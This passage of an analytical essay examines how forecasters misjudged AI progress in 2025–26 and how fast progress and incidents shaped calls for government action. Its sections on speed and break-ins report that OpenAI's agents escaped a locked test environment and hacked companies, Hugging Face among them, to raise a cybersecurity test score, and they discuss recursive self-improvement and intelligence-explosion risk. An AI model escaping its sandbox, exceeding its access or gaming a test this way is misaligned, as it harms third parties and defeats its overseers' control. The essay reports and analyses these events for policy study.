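| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times |

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis from early 2026, put the newer trend at about tenfold growth a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. That had apparently not happened by November, when *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited a report in The Information that the doubling time was 3.6 months. The report also said that the newest models could complete tasks that take a person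 about a working week.

The time horizon is much less informative about ordinary work. When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it warned that AI agents still couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote assistant's job. METR's latest update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. For this update, METR added longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

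The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He used AI companies' figures about their own research work. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for vague or impossible requests. Extrapolating METR's chart gives tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

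Part of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam accepts that a specialist might do the same task up to ten times faster. A full factor of ten would shrink the gap to a factor of three or four. A forecast of METR's horizon can also be correct even if the models do worse than expected in an office. But anyone who read the chart as a forecast of unsupervised office work has overestimated progress by a lot.

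### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It describes in detail a scenario in which AI takes over programming at the leading AI company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. *AI 2027* is probably the best-known forecast of very fast progress, so it is a good test of whether even aggressive forecasts turn out too slow.

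AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. A pace of 50% means that a change took twice as long as predicted. OpenAI's valuation, for instance, rose from $300 billion in April to $500 billion in October, roughly a third of the predicted pace, because the leading company in the scenario got there in June. The group also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated revenue, predicting $18 billion for the leading company when OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

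The group was assessing its own predictions, and several of its choices affected the result. It got its headline figure of 65% by averaging within each category first, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. That figure is at least less flattering than the simple average of all 15, which is 75%, or the median, which is 84%. For the time horizon, METR's measurements were at 104% of the pace in the group's original model but only 66% of the pace in its published graph, which contained an error.

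The group's verdicts on the story's descriptions of the world are harder to check. It judged its own prediction that AIs would "function more like employees" in 2025 to be fairly accurate, mainly because of programming agents, but the AI Forecast Ledger marked Altman's similar claim about the workforce as a failure.

By August 2026, AI progress had moved closer to the scenario's pace, reaching 70–90% of it according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The scenario still looked too fast, but a good forecaster might have expected that. As Benjamin Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, *AI 2027* describes what its writers considered the most likely course of events, but they thought progress would more likely than not be slower. Forecasts of a date often have a long tail of much later possibilities,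 which makes the median later than the single most likely date.

### A panel that expected slower progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel has mostly erred the other way. It includes more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The experts aren't all AI researchers, so the panel is a much broader group than AI Digest's readers.

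In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost at once.

The set has only 15 problems, as a reader of the report pointed out, so a few correct answers make a large difference in percentage terms. A score of 14% means about two correct answers, and 33% means five. When the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the problems that some model could already solve. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, or eight problems, and doesn't explain why this differs from the institute's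 figure. The experts' forecast was too low on either figure.

An AI model nearly reached the panel experts' end-of-2026 forecast for the 80% time horizon before the survey had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and told panellists that the longest 80% horizon so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. The institute noted that on 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

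Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original estimate from before the trend sped up. A doubling time of four months would have given about 6.4 hours. The experts' median matched the older, slower trend, whether or not they calculated it this way.

The median expert gave even odds of AI reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters thus expected faster progress than experts did, the reverse of the pattern on AI in the 2022 tournament. If the horizon doubled every four months from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in about October 2026.

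Nobody can yet score the panel's longer forecasts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defines this as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. If panellists do reach that agreement, the median forecast for when is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

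The Metaculus crowd's date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, while benchmark scores rose. The question requires one system to meet several conditions, so a single difficult condition can delay the date. The people forecasting may also have changed, which is why *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows individual forecasters. Three members of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again in 2026. If their forecasts had been consistently too slow, we would expect their dates to move steadily earlier.

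In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the second change. Programming agents had improved faster than the three had expected over the previous three to five months, and new data led them to shorten their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

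### The speed-up at Anthropic

A METR report of 5 November 2026 surprised even some forecasters who had expected fast progress. METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up AI research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80% of the extra speed to AI.

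Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this meant a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Their forecasts were less than three months old, and even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, that is more than 4.6 bits of surprise. By this measure, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario they had been grading as too fast. They all moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

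Others had recorded low expectations too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. Zvi wrote that the result didn't surprise him. Without a number he wrote down beforehand, that is as hard to check as reported surprise.

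However, METR's figure is an estimate with a very wide range. If the overall speed-up were 1.3 times and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.24 times, which is within Greenblatt's range. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It added that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain much of it.

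Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the data could help competitors. For now, Anthropic's report gives a good reason to think these forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, but it doesn't resolve their forecasts as a published benchmark score would.

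### Who errs, and about what?

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress, up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to 18 months. That rule fits recent claims better than older ones, since Hinton's prediction about radiologists is five years overdue.

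Todd, a member of the institute's panel, was also grading himself. Two of his five formal forecasts were much too slow and three fell within his ranges. He had expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but those forecasts were too low because the faster trend continued.

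Because everyone was forecasting the same 18 months, their errors had a common cause. If progress had returned to the older trend, the cautious groups would have looked right and Todd's ranking might have been reversed. The ranking is better evidence of who was right about this period than of who has a lasting bias.

Mathematics produced some of the largest misses. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't formally validated it. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, so a valid proof would be 3.8 bits of surprise for him.

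Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* had the leading company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. But most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on employment or the size of the economy.

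The error can vary within one person's predictions, as it did in Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026. She had finished third in AI Digest's survey, so she was a good forecaster by recent standards. In January she chose five kinds of task and predicted two milestones for each, an easier one that she gave about an 80% chance of being reached by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about 20%. In her August review (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she thought AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

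Her own list supports that only weakly. By 13 August, AI had clearly reached two of the ten milestones: finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably reached a third by making a passable story-based video game. A fourth, writing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal, was disputed because AI had proved new results but might not have been able to explain them well enough. Her probabilities implied five successes by December. If each was equally likely to come at any time, we would expect three or four by mid-August, so the count roughly matched her forecast.

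AI progressed much faster than she forecast in mathematics and a little faster in games, but roughly as she expected in making videos and organising events. She knew of no wedding that AI had planned from start to finish, and it wasn't clear that AI could manage a child's birthday party. Computers can often check answers in mathematics and programming, so developers can train a model by rewarding it for correct results. This is much harder for a party, because success depends on other people and nobody can score thousands of attempts. Forecasters who judged a task's difficulty for AI by how hard people find it would therefore have expected too little of AI in mathematics and too much in everyday errands.

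## How has fast progress been used to call for government action?

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and AI developers have cited fast progress as a reason for governments to act, but their arguments differ. Some say AI is improving so quickly that there is little time to prepare. Some say it has improved more than they expected. Others point to harm that AI has already done or nearly done. Someone who had forecast every MATH score correctly would not have been surprised by the results, but might still find the speed of progress alarming.

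### The first calls, 2023–24

The best-known early call came on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It eventually collected 31,810 signatures, including Yoshua Bengio's.

The signatories appealed mainly to speed, describing the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race". They also argued that not even the developers could predict or reliably control their systems. This second argument is close to an appeal to surprise, but it concerns how systems behave rather than how soon they arrive. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and replied, "That point is now."

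The Future of Life Institute's open letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if AI labs didn't pause quickly. According to Fortune (2023), it also asked for new regulators, liability rules for harm caused by AI and more public money for safety research. The institute soon clarified in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not cover all AI research or products already on the market.

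In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It didn't mention speed or include a request to slow down.

Bengio's testimony to the US Senate that July most clearly used surprise to argue for government action. He now expected human-level AI sooner, which left less time to prepare, so he asked for flexible national and international regulation, much more research on safety, and work on defences against dangerous AI systems.

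In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, said that AI's "rapid and uncertain rate of change" made it "especially urgent" to understand the risks. They agreed to study the risks together and to develop policies in their own countries, but accepted no binding limits.

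Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers asked for much more in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They argued that companies were racing to build more capable and more independent systems while safety research and regulation lagged behind. They therefore wanted governments to prepare rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of ability, and to be ready to license or even halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. Their argument is mostly about speed. An advantage of the automatic rules is that nobody has to predict when AI will reach those levels.

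### A law overtaken while lawmakers wrote it

The European Union's AI Act shows why people worry about the speed of legislation. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and based its rules on what a system was for. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on high-risk ones, such as sorting job applications. Most other uses faced few duties or none. Language models fit this scheme badly because the same model can write a poem for one customer and sort job applications for another.

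Changes to the EU's draft AI Act to address general-purpose AI began a year before ChatGPT came out, though ChatGPT often gets the credit for them. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was then chairing talks among the member states, added an article on general-purpose AI, mainly to say that such systems didn't fall under the law just by being general-purpose. The member states later moved towards regulating them, and agreed on their joint position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. They wanted some of the high-risk duties to apply to general-purpose systems, but left the details for later.

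The EU's rules became much more specific after ChatGPT's release. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt for their own products. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn and preferred codes of conduct. Under the deal negotiators reached in December 2023, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the Commission's proposal.

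Even the new threshold was soon outdated. In 2022, training Google's PaLM took about a quarter of the threshold's 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every nine months, as the trend described earlier suggests, it would have reached the threshold 18 months later, in about October 2023, before negotiators had agreed on it. However, the Commission can change the threshold without rewriting the law.

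The Act is good evidence that technology can move faster than legislators, but weaker evidence that the progress was unforeseeable. GPT-3 was already almost a year old when the Commission published its proposal. A better forecast would have helped the drafters, but so would more attention to GPT-3, which developers could already use.

### Developers ask for brakes

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, a research review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, came out in February 2026. Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks, so governments may adopt rules that don't work if they act early, or be left unprotected if they wait. The report also describes harms already happening, such as AI-assisted scams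 and fake sexual images.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a simpler argument about speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In four years, he wrote, AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its main request was that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Early reports counted more than 1,200 signatories, and Willison later reported 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

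Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees wanted the means to slow development if that ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi quotes its statement that acceleration may "at some point in the future" be so high that the world will need to pace AI. He agreed with preparing early, because companies and governments can't build the means to cooperate at the last moment. The signatories are therefore appealing to the speed they expect as well as the speed they have already seen.

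Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company that July.

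He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and governments require this of companies that don't volunteer.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with legal help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that the others comply.

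Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, trying to learn about dangerous AI from the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed that by 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

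Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark and others published a paper on 28 September about where automating AI research could lead. According to GovAI's official summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. Companies can run many copies of an AI system that does research, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more people. If those systems then build better systems, years of progress might happen in months or less, which the researchers call an intelligence explosion.

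The researchers' evidence that progress is already fast comes largely from AI companies. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely did research tasks that would take its staff days. The researchers don't claim that an explosion is certain. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) lists several things they think could prevent it, including shortages of computing power, slow training runs and diminishing returns.

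They asked governments to place auditors inside the companies and to require companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their models are improving. They also suggested limits on how fast models' abilities can grow, the means to shut down dangerous experiments, and emergency plans for cyberattacks, disease outbreaks and sudden unemployment.

| Date | Text | Main appeal | What it asks of governments |
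|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Speed, and systems nobody can predict | A moratorium if labs don't pause; regulators and liability rules |
| July 2023 | Bengio's testimony | Surprise, leading to earlier dates | Regulation, safety research and defences |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Speed and uncertainty | Joint study of risks; national policies |
| May 2024 | *Science* article | Speed | Automatic rules; power to license and halt |
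| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report | Speed, with some harms | No recommendations |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | Expected speed | Tools for slowing development |
| September 2026 | Amodei's essay | Speed and a break-in | Evaluators, limits and international talks |
| September 2026 | Intelligence explosion paper | Expected speed | Auditors, reporting, speed limits and emergency plans |

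Only Bengio's testimony is based mainly on surprise at recent progress. By 2026 the usual argument was a forecast that AI would soon accelerate.

### Whose interests?

When the pause letter appeared in 2023, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on it, according to Fortune. By 2026, the people asking for government help included the chief scientist of one leading AI company and the chief executive of another. They know more than outsiders about how fast models are improving, but they also have a lot of money at stake. The company researchers who signed the September paper signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

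Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition, preparing to sell shares to the public, and promoting a $30 trillion market for its products. He thought that if the public took Amodei's warnings seriously, it should stop trusting him with so much power, and he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Quartz had described an earlier Amodei essay as partly a "positioning statement" for his company.

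*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. In it, the company set out a path to a value above $2 trillion but also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American companies have to tell investors about serious risks, so the warning isn't strong evidence that Anthropic was either sincere or trying to sell itself.

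Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* raises the same problem about Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's argument ("Dario is right") after his company xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its own work.

Amodei has answered such criticism several times. In the September essay he complained that people accuse Anthropic of hype or of trying to shape regulation in its own favour whenever it warns about risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he wrote that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. He also described a "race to the top", in which a careful company's success leads rivals to copy its safety practices to attract the same staff and customers. He admitted that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

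Zvi discussed that admission in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic's safety practices still fall far short of what is needed, so a race that spreads them isn't worth speeding up AI. Zvi also thinks Amodei understates the danger, while others suspect him of exaggerating it to sell shares.

It is also unclear whether slowing down would serve a company's interests. Anthropic would lose customers if it slowed alone, but if all the companies slowed together, the leaders might keep their positions at lower cost. Amodei says that coordination would let companies do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Outsiders therefore have good reason to want independent measurements of the speed-up, particularly when the most striking figures come from the companies.

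### What governments did in 2026

President Donald Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes his view that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run newspaper Global Times also objected, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global rule-making. Congress had not agreed on an alternative, and in mid-September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive.

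On 29 September Trump signed a one-page White House accord with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text at length. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent board members oversee it all.

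The promises are voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends this flexibility and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies for breaking public promises. Its main concern is that the accord doesn't make clear when the government may step in.

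The accord contains two things Amodei had asked for, outside scrutiny and regular meetings on standards, but it doesn't promise evaluators the access employees have or limit the rate of progress. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the promises into law later. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as companies accepting their responsibility. The same day, Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI and ordered the government to call it "Super Intelligence" instead.

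A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that it includes the vice-president, the treasury secretary and Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

Talks with China moved a little further than American legislation. In September the two governments discussed a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents, to keep an accident from becoming a national security crisis. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that the system wasn't yet working and that officials still relied mostly on direct contact. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use that week's talks in Shenzhen to work on warnings and sharing ways to test advanced systems.

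The midterm elections on 3 November changed the prospects for legislation. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new majorities take over in January, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

Some proposals would do much more than the accord. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would stop advanced AI development until a new government department had staff and safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version applies to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same threshold as the EU's Act, although an official would adjust the bill's threshold every year. By contrast, a Trump administration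 executive order rules out requiring companies to get a licence before they release new models.

### Speed or break-ins?

By 2026 AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, which gave governments something new to react to. The pace of progress may therefore explain only part of this activity.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the most serious case. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how the company's agents escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One was Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. By late September, according to Olson, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic,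 though most had caused no known harm.

The break-in explains the timing at least as well as faster progress does. Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and the letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared five days after that. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said the world might have to pace AI so that society had time to protect itself against new abilities. But the break-in probably isn't the whole explanation, because a letter with more than 1,200 signatures takes time to organise, and its request concerned automated AI research rather than hacking.

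Amodei's essay doesn't settle the matter, because both of his reasons date from the same summer and he combines them. The agents in the July incident had too little skill to do great damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident was his evidence that AI agents can behave badly, and the speed of progress was his reason for thinking the next group would be much more capable. If progress were slow, there would be more time for repairs after the same incident.

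The content of these measures is more informative than their timing. The White House accord has companies ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a direct response to the break-ins. It doesn't limit the pace of AI development. Basu describes it as Washington's answer to a series of safety failures. A new bipartisan group in the House, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, also plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised.

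The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident. But as written, the bill might not apply to the July break-in that came just before it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

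Concern about speed is clearer in a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan wanted to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. By late November, Trahan had published an outline of her changes but no new bill text. In his November essay, Amodei asks for speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development.

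In 2023, concern about the pace of progress was enough, without a comparable incident, to prompt a summit and help add rules to a European law already under way. The American measures of 2026 mostly deal with security and oversight. This suggests that the break-ins influenced the US government's actions more than the pace of progress did, while the pace had more influence on what researchers and developers asked for.

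### What voters were worried about

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. At the end of 2025, about 0.6% of Americans named technology as the country's top problem. These results are compatible because the questions differ, and a person can count AI as a major factor in their vote without thinking it the country's biggest problem.

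The exit poll also put AI and data centers in the same question. Data centers, the buildings that house the computers for AI, use a lot of electricity and water, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them. A voter angry about an electricity bill could have given the same answer as one who feared an intelligence explosion.

Researchers would need a survey experiment to find out whether speed itself persuades people. They could tell one randomly chosen group that human-level AI may arrive within a few years and another that it is probably decades away, then ask both about the same regulations. The difference in support would measure the effect of the date. An earlier date might make people want faster action, or convince them that action is hopeless or that their country must not fall behind. An exit poll can't distinguish between these reactions, so the election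 results don't show that short timelines increased support for regulation.

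## Does surprise at the pace justify acting urgently?

A survey experiment could show whether fast progress persuades voters, but not whether it should. Campaigners, researchers and developers have made four arguments for acting soon, often combining them in one speech.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend | AI's abilities are growing quickly. At this rate AI will soon be able to do serious harm. Safeguards take time to build. | Start building them now. | Speed |
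| Failed forecasts | Forecasters have expected too little of AI. Dangerous abilities may therefore arrive well before the expected date. Being late costs far more than being early. | Prepare for an earlier date than the forecast. | Surprise |
| Slow law | Laws take years to make. AI changes a great deal in that time. | Start before the need is obvious. | Speed |
| Changed minds | People who know AI best now expect dangerous systems sooner. Their change of mind is good evidence. | Share their urgency. | Reported surprise |

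Someone who had forecast every benchmark correctly could still argue for urgent action because of the trend or because lawmaking is slow. The other two arguments work only if someone's forecasts were wrong.

Arguing for urgency from both the trend and the failed forecasts is awkward, because the first argument depends on extrapolation working and the second depends on forecasts failing. Someone who makes both arguments could reply that only human judgement failed. Extending the trend would have predicted training costs better than the 2022 tournament's participants did, though extrapolating MATH scores from model size would have predicted them very badly. But if trends are the better guide, a forecast that already follows the trend needs less of a margin for error.

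### Do higher scores soon mean more harm?

Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the argument from the trend relies too much on test scores to predict AI's effects. In their 2025 Knight Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use those products. Even if methods improved without limit, they argue, the later steps would spread the effects over decades. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it.

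Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic made a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. GPT-4's bar exam result is weak evidence that it can practise law, since exams reward memorised knowledge, while a task like preparing a legal filing has no single correct answer. Forecasts have the same weakness. Metaculus users gave "human-machine intelligence parity" a 95% chance by 2040, but that question depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, so the forecast could be correct without being much of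 a guide to AI's effects on the world.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the group behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, replies that the boldest users set the pace, not the most cautious ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis program, but the paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures count people rather than hours, a difference Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

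The group has a better point about whose adoption matters, because its scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model for its own research immediately, without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to adopt it. METR's November 2026 estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic supports this, although the estimate is uncertain and measures research speed, not harm.

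Attackers don't have to wait for institutions either, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* This was a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who shared their view of AI's effect on jobs but worried much more about safety. In their original essay, they wrote that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. But the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so some harm can come before deployment.

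Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue separately about misuse, looking at whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Automated tools have been better than people at finding software weaknesses for years. Anyone could download them, and defenders used them to fix their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids do the same with AI. They also want better screening of orders for synthetic biology products. They call this kind of preparation "resilience" and say it is an urgent priority because freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

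Even two of the best-known sceptics about rapid change want governments to act soon. Their objection to arguing from the trend is strong for mass unemployment but weak for cyberattacks. It is more relevant to what governments should do than to whether they should wait.

### The costs of being early and late

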